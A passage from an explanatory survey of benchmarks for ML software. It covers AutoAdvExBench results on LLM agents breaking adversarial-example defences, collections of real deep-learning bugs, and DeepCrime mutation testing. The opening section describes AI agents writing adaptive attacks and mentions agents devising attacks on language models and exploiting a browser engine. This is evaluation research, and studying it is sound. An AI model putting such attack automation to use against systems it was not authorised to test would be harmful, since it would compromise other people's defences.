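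Sonnet 3.7 broke 13 of the exercises and Sonnet 3.5 broke 18, but chance may account for a good part of the gap. Many of the exercises appear to be duplicates, so the sample is smaller than it looks. In one pair with the same clean accuracy, Sonnet 3.5 broke only the first exercise and Sonnet 3.7 broke only the second.

The design of the agent also matters. When the team gave a model the paper and code and asked for an attack, it broke nothing, even in eight attempts. With up to 30 rounds of debugging, three models together broke three defences. General frameworks for coding agents didn't help much either. The agent behind the March scores was built for this benchmark and divides the work into four stages. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, mostly did worse in it, possibly because they need a different design. The scores therefore depend on both the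 model and its agent program, and a low score might improve with a better program.

### Why agents did worse on real code

The four stages help show where the agents failed. Sonnet 3.7 got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form and obtained a gradient from 22. A one-step attack then worked on 13, and a multi-step attack broke 11.

So the agent failed on 20 defences before it began the attack itself. Some altered the image with ordinary Python code that was difficult to convert into the operations a neural network library uses. Others were random, so their outputs never matched exactly, and the agent didn't recognise that it already had a correct version.

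Old software was the clearest obstacle. Sixteen of the real defences use TensorFlow 1, and no agent broke any of them. The agents kept calling functions that don't exist in that version and spent most of their time on the resulting errors. Without these 16, Sonnet 3.7's score on real code would be 11 of 35, or 31%, still well below its 54% on the exercises. Old libraries therefore explain only part of the gap.

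Carlini and colleagues attribute the gap to the messiness of real code, where the weakness may lie among a thousand irrelevant lines. That probably explains many of the failures, but the real set, unlike the other, also includes Mądry's defence and several later forms of adversarial training, which do make models more robust. The best attack on AWP, one of these defences, cut its accuracy from 85.9% to 61.1%. RobustBench's leading CIFAR-10 network also keeps far more than half its clean accuracy under AutoAttack, so a defence that good would count as unbroken in this benchmark even against an expert.

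A perfect agent would therefore almost certainly score below 100% on the real defences, by an unknown amount. An ensemble that broke 37% of them may have broken a considerably larger share of the breakable ones. Comparing results on the original and simplified versions of each defence would measure the effect of messy code more cleanly.

Even so, the gap is a good reason to distrust results from simplified test subjects. A teacher who rewrites a defence for students removes obsolete libraries, undocumented settings and irrelevant code, all of which a tester of the original has to deal with before finding any weakness. The exercises are still useful for checking whether an agent understands attacks at all, but they are a poor guide to how often it would succeed on code as researchers release it.

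### Can an agent write an adaptive attack?

Some results count against the claim that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. AutoAttack had reduced the k-winners-take-all network's accuracy to 18.50%, and a program that Sonnet 3.5 wrote reduced it to 2.0%, although the two tests may have used different trained copies of the network. Running the agent cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

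But when a defence masked its gradient, so that following it did not help an attacker, Sonnet 3.7 never worked out a fix. In March 2025, agents could do much of the routine work and some of the adaptation but were unreliable at the hardest part.

### Published breaks in the training data

Several of the defences had already been broken in published papers, which may have been in a language model's training data. Carlini and colleagues don't worry much about this because even the best agent had a low success rate, and giving the model the earlier attack paper didn't significantly improve its results.

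The first reason is fairly weak. Even with a low overall rate, memory could have helped on the few defences that the agents did break, and k-winners-take-all, for one, had been publicly broken since 2020. The second is better evidence, but it applies only to the models tested. A more capable model might be able to use an attack paper that Sonnet 3.7 couldn't follow.

SABRE, a defence accepted at a major security conference in 2024, shows that a published break didn't always help the agents. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, traced its apparent robustness to a bug in the original evaluation code. Correcting a single line reduced its robust accuracy to zero. He also broke three later versions. AutoAdvExBench contains three versions of SABRE. The March agents broke the first and third, but their best attack on the second left it classifying 99.2% of the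 images correctly.

The team suggests adding new defences as researchers publish them. That would help with contamination, though scores on an updated set wouldn't be directly comparable with earlier scores.

### Shortcuts, research code and altered defences

An agent may also break a defence by random search, without using gradients or understanding the code. Such a success is a false positive if the score is meant to show that the agent can analyse unfamiliar code. It is still valid as a test of the defence, because any successful attack shows that the defence fails. Carlini and colleagues expect attacks that use the model's internals to do better in the long run, which would make random search less of a concern.

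AutoAdvExBench also warns against applying its results to commercial software. Research code is often badly organised and poorly documented, which makes it harder for an agent to work with. But it is also easier to work with because it is short, while a commercial product may run to hundreds of thousands of lines. The benchmark does not show which difference would matter more.

To get so many defences running, the team may have simplified some or chosen poor settings, so a break here isn't conclusive evidence against the original defence. At least one copy looks suspicious. Trapdoor, which plants weaknesses in a model to catch attackers, classifies only 37.7% of the images correctly before any attack. Its detector may reject many ordinary images, or this copy may not work as intended. This matters less when comparing agents, because they all attack the same copies.

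### No published scores for 2026 models

Claude Opus 4, from 2025, is the newest model with a published score. The team's public record of its runs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, ends with an older model, Sonnet 3.7. *Claudini* (2026), a paper on automated attack research, quotes only the March 2025 figures of 21% and 75%. The published scores predate several generations of models, so they don't show what agents can do now.

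Results on related tasks suggest that current agents would do much better. The agents in *Claudini* devised new algorithms for attacking language models, which outperformed more than 30 existing ones, and the paper argues that automated attack research should be the minimum standard for evaluating a defence. On a benchmark of real flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, The Decoder reports that Claude Mythos Preview, with occasional human hints, gained full control in 21 of 41 cases. Neither task involves old TensorFlow code or defended image classifiers, so these results can't be converted into an AutoAdvExBench score.

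## Collections of real bugs in machine learning programs

A collection of real bugs contains programs with faults that people introduced by accident, usually with a corrected version of each program. In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues called for such a collection for machine learning, as a counterpart to Defects4J.

Several collections of real machine learning bugs now exist, but many of their bugs differ from the ones originally reported. In *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024), Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues traced the bugs in five collections back to their sources. Of the bugs they could assess, fewer than one in six both matched the original and used realistic training data.

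### How researchers collect bugs

Most of these bugs come from two websites, GitHub and Stack Overflow. On GitHub, programmers save changes to a project as commits, each with a short message. If a message mentions fixing something, the code just before that commit may contain a bug that the commit repairs. On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, people post code that doesn't work and can mark one answer as accepted, which provides the fix for the bug in the question.

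Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues (2022) describe the work in most detail in *Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems*. They looked for bugs in programs built with TensorFlow or Keras, two popular frameworks for neural networks. On GitHub, they found about 256,000 commits whose messages contained words such as "bug", "crash" or "fix". They narrowed these to 64,789 by searching the messages for machine learning terms such as "loss" and "layer", then checked 1,264 by hand. On Stack Overflow, they started with about 88,000 questions, dropped those without an accepted answer, and read 798 of the roughly 33,400 that remained. They also went through 1,011 bugs from five earlier datasets.

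Of the 3,073 bugs they checked, they kept 100. They rejected bugs that had nothing to do with machine learning, used an old version of Python or another framework, or lacked the necessary data or a list of required libraries. They could sometimes work around missing information. If a project didn't record its version of Keras, the date of the commit ruled out later releases. If a Stack Overflow post didn't describe its data, they tried the code on a popular dataset and kept the bug only if it appeared with the same cause or symptom.

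Morovati and colleagues report that only 3.5% of the GitHub bugs and 2.9% of the Stack Overflow bugs were reproducible. The rest include bugs that Morovati's team rejected for their Python version or subject, whether or not they could be reproduced. The figures therefore don't establish that only 3% of deep learning bugs can be reproduced, although Shah, Rahman and Khomh (2024) cite them as evidence of this in *Towards Enhancing the Reproducibility of Deep Learning Bugs*.

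Shah and colleagues reproduced 148 of 165 bugs, or 90%, by allowing more repairs. Almost none of the posted code ran as it stood, so they added whatever was missing and sorted their additions into ten "edit actions", such as generating input data, building the network or choosing its settings. One user's program crashed while computing a table of right and wrong answers for each class. The post didn't include the data, so the team made some up, added a missing import statement, and got the same error. Made-up data is often good enough to reproduce a crash like this, but it is riskier for a bug whose only symptom is poor accuracy, because accuracy depends on the data.

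Silent bugs produce bad results without an error message. One of Morovati's 100 bugs is in a small network that should learn XOR, a rule that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The programmer gave the last layer the wrong activation function, the function that turns a layer's sums into its output. The program runs to the end, but the loss never changes and the accuracy stays near 66%.

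### Five collections

The oldest of the five collections, TFBugs2018, comes from *An Empirical Study on TensorFlow Program Bugs* (2018), which examined the causes and symptoms of bugs in programs that use TensorFlow. (Bugs inside the frameworks themselves are a separate subject, with their own collections such as *BugsInDLLs*.)

*DeepLocalize* (Wardat, Le and Rajan, 2021) describes a tool of the same name that monitors the numbers inside a network during training and reports the layer where they stop changing or become invalid. The paper tests the tool on faulty Keras programs from Stack Overflow posts with a score of at least five, complete code and available training data, and on some from GitHub. One version of the tool recognised 34 of 40 programs as faulty and correctly located the fault in 21.

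*DeepFD* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2022) is also both a tool and a collection. The tool uses classifiers trained to diagnose a fault from records of a training run. The collection leaves out crashes and includes only Keras programs with poor accuracy or loss, over half of which contain more than one type of fault. Cao's team counts 58 programs, while Jahangirova and colleagues found 52. Thirty-four of those 52 have the same sources as bugs in DeepLocalize, but Cao's team rebuilt them separately and the files differ. Because of this overlap, a tool's results on the two collections are not fully independent.

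*An Empirical Study on Tensor Shape Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Wu et al., 2021) presents SFData, a collection of programs that crash because of a tensor shape fault. A tensor is an array of numbers, and each operation in a network requires tensors of a certain shape. For example, a layer that takes 784 numbers in a row may crash if given a 28 by 28 grid.

The fifth collection, Defects4ML, contains Morovati's 100 bugs. It is the only one of the five designed as a benchmark for other people's tools. Each bug comes with a faulty and a fixed program, the data, the exact library versions and a test. Because training is partly random, most tests that check accuracy run each version ten times and compare the averages.

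| Collection | Bugs | From GitHub | From Stack Overflow | Original purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFBugs2018 | 151 | 75 | 76 | Study of causes and symptoms |
| DeepLocalize | 41 | 11 | 30 | Evaluating a tool that locates faults |
| DeepFD | 52 | 5 | 47 | Evaluating a tool that diagnoses and locates faults |
| SFData | 146 | 0 | 146 | Study and repair of tensor shape faults |
| Defects4ML | 100 | 62 | 38 | Shared benchmark |

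Jahangirova and colleagues wanted to include a sixth collection, gDefects4DL, which had 64 bugs, each with faulty and fixed versions and a separate environment for running it. However, the download link and the project's website no longer worked. The makers of gDefects4DL confirmed the problem but had not provided the data when the team submitted its paper.

### Four conditions for a realistic bug

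In October 2026, Jahangirova and colleagues revised their paper, changing the share of realistic bugs from 18.5% to 15.4% and the share they could reproduce from 52% to 54%. Some papers still cite the figures from the 2024 version.

To count as realistic, a bug has to meet four conditions. The team gives an example of a bug that fails each one.

1. **The faulty code matches its source.** One Stack Overflow user posted a network with nine outputs. DeepFD's copy has 3,557 outputs, reads a different column of the data and uses a different loss function.
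2. **The fix matches its source.** Another user's program read handwritten digits with only 10% accuracy. The accepted answer pointed out a likely typo, which made the program rescale the training labels instead of the test data, and said that correcting it raised accuracy to 95%. DeepFD's fix also changes the batch size (the number of images per training step) and two activation functions. One of the new functions is unsuitable for choosing among ten digits.
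3. **The training data matches its source.** A user wanted to predict the toxicity of chemicals, but the model predicted zero whenever the correct value was negative. The last layer used ReLU, a function that turns every negative number into zero. The post listed some of the expected outputs to illustrate the problem. DeepLocalize's makers took that list, split it into eight columns and used it as the training data, so the program no longer contains any information about the chemicals.
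4. **The training data is realistic.** A user who was trying to build a model for MNIST posted code that trains on artificial data instead. It has 10,000 rows containing only ones, labelled "true", and 10,000 rows containing only zeros, labelled "false". DeepFD uses the same data.

The results in the DeepLocalize paper already contained a sign of a problem with the toxicity program. Its loss rose from 0.37 to 0.63 after the fix, although a fix should normally lower it. For two of the other 40 programs, Wardat and colleagues report identical results before and after the fix. A single run can be misleading, but a faulty program that performs as well as the repaired one is a poor test for a tool that looks for bad performance.

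Jahangirova's team applied the conditions fairly leniently. They ignored extra print statements and differences in wording that don't affect what the program does. If a post showed only part of a program, only that part had to match. If an answer suggested changing a setting without giving a value, they accepted any new value. Two team members checked every bug independently and settled disagreements in meetings.

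The fourth condition is the most debatable. In the example above, DeepFD's makers copied the user's data exactly. The bug is real in the ordinary sense, because a person made this mistake while training on rows of ones and zeros. Beginners often try out code on such toy data. Jahangirova and colleagues object that a fault in such a program may have little to do with failures on realistic data. That is a good reason not to use these bugs to predict how well a tool will work on serious projects, but they can still be useful for checking whether the tool recognises a particular mistake.

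### From 490 bugs to 47

The five collections contain 490 bugs, but Jahangirova and colleagues excluded 185 before applying the conditions. Most of these were in TFBugs2018. None of its 75 GitHub bugs had a link to the original code, and 20 of its Stack Overflow entries were how-to questions with no bug to fix. Seven Defects4ML entries contained no real bug because the faulty and fixed programs were identical or differed only in variable names and print statements.

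That left 305 eligible bugs. The faulty code matched its source in 161 of them (52.8%), the fix matched in 222 (72.8%), and both matched in 127 (41.6%). The training data matched in 219 (71.8%) and was realistic in 130 (42.6%). Only 47 bugs (15.4%) met all four conditions.

| Collection | Bugs | Eligible | Code and fix match | All four conditions | Attempted | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
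| TFBugs2018 | 151 | 21 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| DeepLocalize | 41 | 38 | 13 | 11 | 11 | 6 |
| DeepFD | 52 | 36 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| SFData | 146 | 142 | 44 | 1 | 44 | 29 |
| Defects4ML | 100 | 68 | 48 | 29 | 29 | 12 |
| Total | 490 | 305 | 127 | 47 | 90 | 49 |

SFData accounts for much of the low total. People who ask about a shape error often post random numbers of the right shape, which is enough to show the crash, so only one SFData bug met the two data conditions and the two code conditions. Without SFData, 46 of 163 bugs (28%) met all four. Jahangirova and colleagues accepted that realistic data is irrelevant to these crashes and dropped the data conditions for SFData when choosing which bugs to run, which raised the number of eligible bugs from 47 to 90.

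The changes to the code are a bigger problem for anyone using the collections as ground truth. In some DeepLocalize programs, Wardat's team shortened the training or reduced the amount of data in the faulty version. Either change can lower accuracy by itself, so it adds a second fault that the original user never had. In some DeepFD programs, the faulty version has 20% less training data than the source, and the fixed version restores it. A tool that reports too little data in such a program would be correct, but it would get no credit if the ground truth listed only the fault from the original post. One bug in Defects4ML has its faulty and fixed versions swapped.

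Many of these changes were made to fill gaps. About 84% of the eligible bugs come from Stack Overflow, where posts often leave out part of the code or the data. Jahangirova and colleagues compare the resulting programs to mutants, because in both cases someone has inserted the fault deliberately. They also note a risk of unconscious bias when the people who fill the gaps will then evaluate their own tool on the resulting programs.

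Even the realistic bugs come from a narrow range of programs. Jahangirova's team identified a well-known public dataset in 90 of the bugs, and 52 of those use MNIST. Keras programs make up 71% of the eligible bugs. The most common faults are wrong activation functions, wrong data preparation and missing layers, while 16 types of fault appear only once. DeepCrime, a tool for making mutants, was motivated by the question of how closely faults inserted on purpose resemble these bugs.

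### Twenty runs of each version

Jahangirova and colleagues then ran the faulty and fixed versions of all 90 bugs 20 times each. For a crash, the faulty program had to fail in all 20 runs and the fixed one had to finish in all 20.

For bad performance, the worst result of the fixed program had to be at least as good as the best result of the faulty one. Suppose the faulty version's accuracy ranges from 61% to 70%. A fixed version that ranges from 72% to 80% meets this requirement, but one that ranges from 69% to 80% doesn't, even if its average is much higher. The team also required a statistically significant difference and a non-negligible effect size, measured with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between the two averages by the typical spread of the results.

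The rule about best and worst results becomes stricter as the number of runs grows, because each extra run could make the two ranges overlap. Bugs that pass it are convenient for evaluating tools, since a single run of each version will nearly always show the difference. But real bugs with smaller or less regular effects will fail, and programmers may need the most help with those.

The team reproduced 49 of the 90 bugs (54%), and 46 of those behaved consistently in every run. The other three were all from DeepLocalize. They presumably passed the statistical test but had overlapping ranges, although the paper requires both a passed test and ranges that don't overlap.

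Version problems caused 19 of the 41 failures. Jahangirova and colleagues used the library versions listed in Defects4ML, but the other collections either didn't specify versions or specified old ones they couldn't install. For those, they used recent versions of Python and TensorFlow, so they had to adapt and sometimes rewrite the code. They argue that a bug must run on current software to be useful for evaluating new tools. Their 54% figure therefore reflects both how carefully the collections were made and how well they still work with current software.

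Only two of the 17 Defects4ML bugs that could not be reproduced had software version problems. Four produced errors in the supplied code, two had a fixed version that did worse than the faulty one, and nine showed no statistically significant difference between the two versions. In an earlier study, the same five researchers could reproduce only 9 of DeepFD's 58 bugs.

The 49 also include 29 tensor shape crashes, which didn't have to meet the data conditions. Outside SFData, 46 bugs met all four conditions, and 20 of those were reproducible. Even if SFData's one fully realistic bug is also reproducible, the five collections contain only 21 bugs that are both realistic and reproducible by these standards, which is too few to compare testing tools with much confidence.

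### AIFaultBench

In October 2026, Shah, Rahman and Khomh released *AIFaultBench*, a much larger collection of 770 bugs from 105 GitHub projects belonging to 76 organisations. Users reported the bugs between July 2016 and July 2026. Shah's team cites the 2024 percentages from Jahangirova and colleagues as a reason for building the collection.

They began with active projects that had at least 500 stars, and required each to have at least ten watchers and ten closed issues, which are bug reports or requests that the maintainers have dealt with. This left 3,289 projects with 977,172 closed issues. The team sampled 1,000 of these as candidate bug reports, spread over six classes of system, and scored how complete each one was. A report gained a point for each of these it contained and lost a point for each it lacked:

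- a description of the failure;
- steps or code for reproducing it;
- evidence such as an error message;
- information about the required libraries and data.

They kept reports with a positive total, which means at least three of the four. They also looked for a commit that fixed the bug, as evidence that the developers had taken it seriously. After they removed requests for help or new features, the 770 reports remained.

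For each bug, the team retrieved the project's code at a recorded commit and wrote a script to trigger the failure, using the edit actions from their 2024 study. They allowed three hours per bug. They fixed the random seeds, which determine the random numbers a program uses, and ran the script three times. A crash had to produce the exact error message in the report each time. For a silent bug, the numerical result had to be within 5% of the value the user had reported. If the user reported a loss of 0.40, for example, all three runs had to end between 0.38 and 0.42.

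They reproduced 652 bugs, or 84.7%. Hugging Face's *AIFaultBench* page, where users can download the data, gives the share for each class.

| Class of system | Bugs | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | 307 | 83% |
| Infrastructure for large language models | 151 | 75% |
| AI agents | 130 | 92% |
| Other machine learning | 118 | 86% |
| Reinforcement learning | 40 | 92% |
| AI tooling | 24 | 100% |

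Of the 118 failures, 46 needed something the team didn't have, such as particular hardware, an operating system, private data or a password for an online service. The other 72 either didn't show the reported behaviour on the recorded version of the code or ran into changes in library versions or random variation. The collection keeps these bugs, with a record of what went wrong, which helps the next person who tries and lets readers check that the team didn't drop the hard cases after the selection stage.

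The whole project took about 1,640 person-hours, or roughly 2.1 hours per bug. That is close to a year's work for one person.

Each bug in AIFaultBench comes with the project's actual code, so nobody had to guess the rest of a program from a fragment, as happened with the older collections. It also covers language models and agents, which the other five collections don't. But its bugs come from detailed reports on popular, active Python projects, and Shah and colleagues warn that neither the mix of bugs nor the share reproduced should be taken as typical of AI software in general. Its set-up scripts also download old code and libraries from the internet, so they may stop working if someone deletes a project or withdraws a package.

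### Why 84.7% and 54% aren't comparable

The two teams meant different things by "reproduced", so the two percentages don't show that AIFaultBench is much more reliable than the older collections, though it may be.

| | Realism audit | AIFaultBench |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the bugs | Outsiders | The people who built the collection |
| Starting set | 90 bugs with matching code and fixes | 770 bugs with detailed reports |
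| Input data | Original and realistic, except for tensor shape bugs | Made-up data allowed |
| Runs | 20 of the faulty version and 20 of the fixed one | Three of the faulty version |
| Crashes | Faulty version always fails, fixed version always finishes | Error message matches the report exactly |
| Silent bugs | Fixed version clearly better | Result within 5% of the reported value |

The biggest difference is that Jahangirova and colleagues tested whether the fix works, whereas Shah and colleagues tested only whether the failure appears. Shah and colleagues say that their evidence doesn't establish whether a repair is correct, and they advise anyone evaluating repair tools to add further tests. Under the audit's standard, some of the 652 bugs would probably have failed because the fix made too little difference, as happened with nine bugs from Defects4ML.

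Suppose a user reports a bug in a model with 60% accuracy. If three runs give 58%, 61% and 62%, the bug counts as reproduced in AIFaultBench, because all three are between 57% and 63%. If the fixed program ranges from 61% to 66% over 20 runs, the bug fails the audit, because the fixed version's worst run is below the faulty version's best.

The audit's rule is more lenient in some cases, though. Suppose another user reports 10% accuracy, but the faulty program gets 20% every time and the fixed one gets 95%. This bug passes the audit's performance test but fails AIFaultBench's check, because 20% is too far from the reported value. The user may have had another problem that neither program contains.

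The teams also faced different obstacles. Jahangirova and colleagues ran other people's programs, often years later and on newer software, while Shah's team prepared each environment themselves and had already screened out reports with too little information. To compare the collections fairly, an independent team would have to run a sample from each under the same rules. Nobody appears to have done this for AIFaultBench, which is only a few weeks old.

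### JunoBench and crashes in notebooks

Many people develop models in Jupyter notebooks, which divide a program into cells that the user can run in any order. The results of earlier cells stay in memory, so running a cell twice can cause a crash, for example if the first run deletes a column of data that the second run needs.

*JunoBench* (Wang, Nilsson and colleagues, 2026) contains 111 notebook crashes from Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, and uses software from June 2025. Twenty come from running cells in the wrong order. The rest involve common libraries for machine learning, data handling and charts, with a similar number of crashes for each main library.

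The team required each reproduced crash to occur in the same cell as the original, with the same error message and the same chain of function calls. They reproduced and fixed 74 of the first 174 candidates and 37 of the next 93, or 42% overall, and discarded the rest. Because they only needed to reproduce the crash, they could shrink large datasets, including one image dataset that went from 2.5 GB to 94 MB and still produced the same error.

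Wang and colleagues wrote the fixes themselves, so JunoBench wouldn't meet the audit's second condition, which requires a fix from the source, but every bug has a working fix. A single command runs all the notebooks and checks that each faulty version crashes and each fixed version finishes. The team also archived a Docker image, which contains all the necessary software, so users don't depend on old libraries staying online.

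### RepGen and automated reproduction

Much of the effort of building these collections goes into reproducing bugs by hand, and language models can now do part of that work. Shah, Rahman and Khomh (2026) describe RepGen, a tool that takes a bug report and the project's code, searches for the relevant parts, makes a plan and writes a script to trigger the bug. It checks the script for errors and uses a language model to judge whether the script fits the report. If the user allows it, RepGen then installs the required libraries, runs the script and uses a language model to compare the result with the reported failure.

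RepGen reproduced 85 (80%) of 106 deep learning bugs from 16 GitHub projects. The best of 24 set-ups that used language models without RepGen's method reproduced 60%. In a separate trial with 27 developers, those with RepGen's help reproduced bugs about 23% more often and took 57% less time.

In one example, a program should have replaced the value −100, a marker for missing data, before passing its input to a neural network. Instead, it passed on the original input without crashing. RepGen generated a script that captured the network's input and showed that it still contained −100. This is better evidence of the bug than a low accuracy score, which could have many causes.

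The last step is the weakest for building benchmarks. Shah and colleagues warn that a language model can misread a program's output, particularly for silent bugs, and wrongly report that the bug was reproduced. In a benchmark, that mistake would become part of the ground truth, and a testing tool could lose points for failing to find a bug that isn't there. RepGen saves its scripts and logs, so a person can check each result before adding the bug to a collection.

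## DeepCrime: faults inserted on purpose

DeepCrime is a tool that inserts common mistakes into working neural network programs. Few bugs in the collections described in section 6 are both realistic and reproducible, so researchers often make faulty programs themselves. They then know exactly what is wrong with each program, but not whether it behaves like one broken by accident.

### Mutation testing in ordinary software

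Mutation testing dates from the 1970s and was originally a way to check a program's tests. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every mutant. Suppose a shop's program gives a discount to customers aged 65 or over, and a mutant gives it only to customers over 65. Tests with customers aged 30 and 80 pass on both versions, so the mutant survives. A test with a customer aged exactly 65 passes on the original and fails on the mutant, so it "kills" the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill, leaving out equivalent mutants, which always give the same output as the original.

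Panichella and Liem (2021), in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, describe the two hypotheses behind mutation testing. The competent programmer hypothesis holds that programmers write nearly correct code, so small changes resemble their mistakes. The coupling effect hypothesis holds that tests that detect simple faults will also detect most complex ones. The evidence for mutation testing in ordinary software is fairly good. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, cite a study of Java projects in which test suites with higher mutation scores detected more real faults, and one at Google in which tests written to kill mutants caught real bugs.

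Mutants can also serve as test subjects for comparing bug finders.

### Before or after training

A tool can insert a fault into a neural network before or after training. *DeepMutation* (2018) proposed both approaches, but its successor, DeepMutation++, only alters trained networks. For example, it adds random noise to some of the weights, swaps two neurons, or deletes a layer. This is quick because the network doesn't need retraining, but programmers don't alter trained weights by mistake.

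*DeepCrime* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella, 2021) instead changes the program or the training data and then trains the network from scratch, so the fault can affect what the network learns, as a real mistake would.

However, training usually starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, so two runs of the same program produce slightly different networks. If a mutant misclassifies an image that the original classified correctly, the inserted fault may not be the cause. DeepCrime therefore trains both versions many times and compares the results statistically.

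### The 24 operators

A mutation operator is a rule for making one kind of change. Humbatova's team derived theirs from three earlier studies of real faults, which covered 793 faults according to Jahangirova and colleagues. Humbatova's team left out faults that always cause a crash, since any test set would detect those. They defined 35 operators and built 24. Ten of the 11 they didn't build alter the network's layers, for example by removing one, which can force further changes elsewhere or crash the program.

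| What the operators change | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 5 | Give some examples the wrong label |
| Training settings | 4 | Lower the learning rate |
| Activation functions | 3 | Remove one from a layer |
| Regularisation (measures against overfitting) | 5 | Change the dropout rate |
| Weights | 3 | Start training from different initial weights |
| Loss function | 1 | Replace it |
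| Optimiser | 2 | Replace it |
| Validation data | 1 | Train without it |

The operator that changes labels imitates careless labelling. The user picks a class and a percentage, or lets DeepCrime use the most common class. With 1,000 pictures of cats and a setting of 20%, DeepCrime changes the labels of 200 of them before training.

Another operator imitates a dataset that is too small by removing the same share of training data from every class. DeepCrime can search for a suitable percentage by repeatedly halving the range, which avoids mutants so badly broken that almost any test would expose them. Suppose the tests detect the loss of 99%, 49.5% and 24.8% of the data, but not 12.4%. DeepCrime then tries 18.6% and, if the tests detect that too, 15.5%. The search stops there because the remaining range is narrower than five percentage points.

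A third operator removes a layer's activation function. Without it, the layer only multiplies and adds, so it and the next layer together can do no more than one layer, just as doubling a number and then tripling it is the same as multiplying it by six. The network still runs but can learn only simpler patterns. Half of the mutants made this way were detectable on a network that reads MNIST digits, but none were on one that recognises speakers, so the severity of this mistake can depend on the program.

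### When a test set kills a mutant

By default, DeepCrime trains the original program 20 times and the mutant 20 times, and measures the accuracy of all 40 networks on the same test set. The test set kills the mutant if

p < 0.05 and d ≥ 0.5.

Here p is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the mutation had no effect. As in the audit of real bugs, d is Cohen's d, the gap between the averages relative to the spread.

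The invented example below uses five runs of each version to keep the numbers short. Mutant A is missing 30% of its training data, and mutant B is missing 5%.

| | Accuracy in five runs (%) | Average | d | p | Killed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.8, 98.9, 99.0, 99.1, 99.2 | 99.0 | | | |
| Mutant A | 98.3, 98.4, 98.5, 98.6, 98.7 | 98.5 | 3.2 | 0.001 | yes |
| Mutant B | 98.7, 98.8, 98.9, 99.0, 99.1 | 98.9 | 0.63 | 0.35 | no |

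The spread is 0.158 points in each row, so d is 0.5/0.158 for A and 0.1/0.158 for B. The p-values come from an ordinary t-test, which is close to the statistical model DeepCrime uses. Mutant B's effect is large enough to pass the second condition, but with five runs it could easily be due to chance. With 20 runs and the same averages and spread, p would fall to about the 0.05 limit.

DeepCrime scores a test set by comparing it with the training data, to which a network is most sensitive. Suppose the training data reveals any removal of 5% or more of the examples, but the test set reveals only removals of 25% or more. The settings go up to 99%, so the test set's mutation score for this operator is (99 − 25)/(99 − 5), or 79%.

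Humbatova and colleagues tried DeepCrime on five systems, which took 13,400 training runs. They also checked whether its score falls when a test set gets worse. For MNIST, they removed the difficult cases by keeping only the 4,813 test images on which the network was completely confident. DeepCrime's score fell by 88%, while DeepMutation++'s fell by 14%. On three other systems, DeepCrime's score fell by 33% to 100% and DeepMutation++'s by 3% to 27%.

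This is good evidence that DeepCrime's score responds to the quality of a test set, but the comparison with DeepMutation++ isn't entirely fair. DeepMutation++ averages its score over individual inputs, so the score may change little when half the inputs are removed. Part of the gap may therefore come from the formulas and not from the mutants. A sensitive score also doesn't prove that the mutants resemble real faults.

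### The same mutant can get different verdicts

In *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks*, Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2022) checked whether DeepCrime's rule gives the same answer each time. They trained 200 copies of its MNIST network, and 200 more with each of five amounts of training data removed. They then repeatedly drew 20 originals and 20 mutants at random and applied the rule.

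| Training data removed | How often the rule declared a mutant |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| 3.12% | 13% |
| 9.29% | 45% |
| 12.38% | 47% |
| 18.57% | 85% |
| 30.93% | 100% |

The 6% in the first row is less worrying than Tambon's team suggests, because a test with a threshold of p < 0.05 should give a false alarm about 5% of the time. The middle rows are a bigger problem. If two researchers each train their own networks with 9.29% of the data missing, they will reach opposite verdicts about half the time.

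The condition on d doesn't help here because, in a simple comparison of 20 runs with 20 others, any difference with p below 0.05 already has a d above 0.6.

Tambon and colleagues propose reporting the probability that a test set kills the mutant, estimated by repeating the comparison on many random samples of networks. This is more informative than a single yes or no, but it requires more trained networks. DeepCrime's search tends to end near the smallest detectable change, where the verdict is least stable. Mutants that the rule detects nearly every time are a better choice for ground truth.

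### How many real bugs DeepCrime can recreate

In their audit of five collections of real bugs, Jahangirova and colleagues split each bug into the separate changes that its fix makes. They then checked by hand whether DeepCrime has an operator for each change.

| Collection | Bugs it could fully recreate | Components it could recreate |
|---|---|---|
| TFBugs2018 | 0 of 21 | 0 of 25 |
| DeepLocalize | 19 of 38 | 64 of 93 |
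| DeepFD | 19 of 36 | 89 of 114 |
| Defects4ML | 23 of 68 | 61 of 142 |
| SFData | 1 of 142 | 4 of 173 |
| Total | 62 of 305 (20%) | 218 of 547 (40%) |

The low total is mostly due to two collections. SFData contains tensor shape crashes, which DeepCrime leaves out on purpose. TFBugs2018 uses plain TensorFlow, but DeepCrime works only with Keras. Three of DeepCrime's operators nevertheless come from the study behind TFBugs2018. Without these two collections, DeepCrime could recreate 43% of the remaining bugs and 61% of the components.

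About 38% of the bugs have more than one component, and one has 13. DeepCrime makes only one change at a time, so a user would have to apply it repeatedly to recreate these bugs. In one Stack Overflow program, the optimiser, loss function, batch size, activation functions and number of training rounds were all wrong. DeepCrime has an operator for each of these, so it could in principle recreate the bug in several steps. Other bugs include wrong data preprocessing or a missing layer. Both faults are common, but none of the 24 operators covers either. Jahangirova's team suggests adding common combinations of faults to mutation tools, since trying every combination would take too much computation.

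These figures show which code changes DeepCrime could make. The team didn't generate the mutants and compare their behaviour with that of the original bugs.

### Whether mutants and real faults fail on the same inputs

Ahmed and colleagues did compare behaviour. They took 86 faults with known fixes, made mutants of each fixed program with DeepCrime and DeepMutation++, and ran every version five times. For each test input t, they calculated how often the mutant got it wrong when the fixed program got it right, M(t), and did the same for the real fault, F(t). They then used two scores:

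coupling = sum of min(M(t), F(t)) / sum of M(t)

similarity = sum of min(M(t), F(t)) / sum of max(M(t), F(t))

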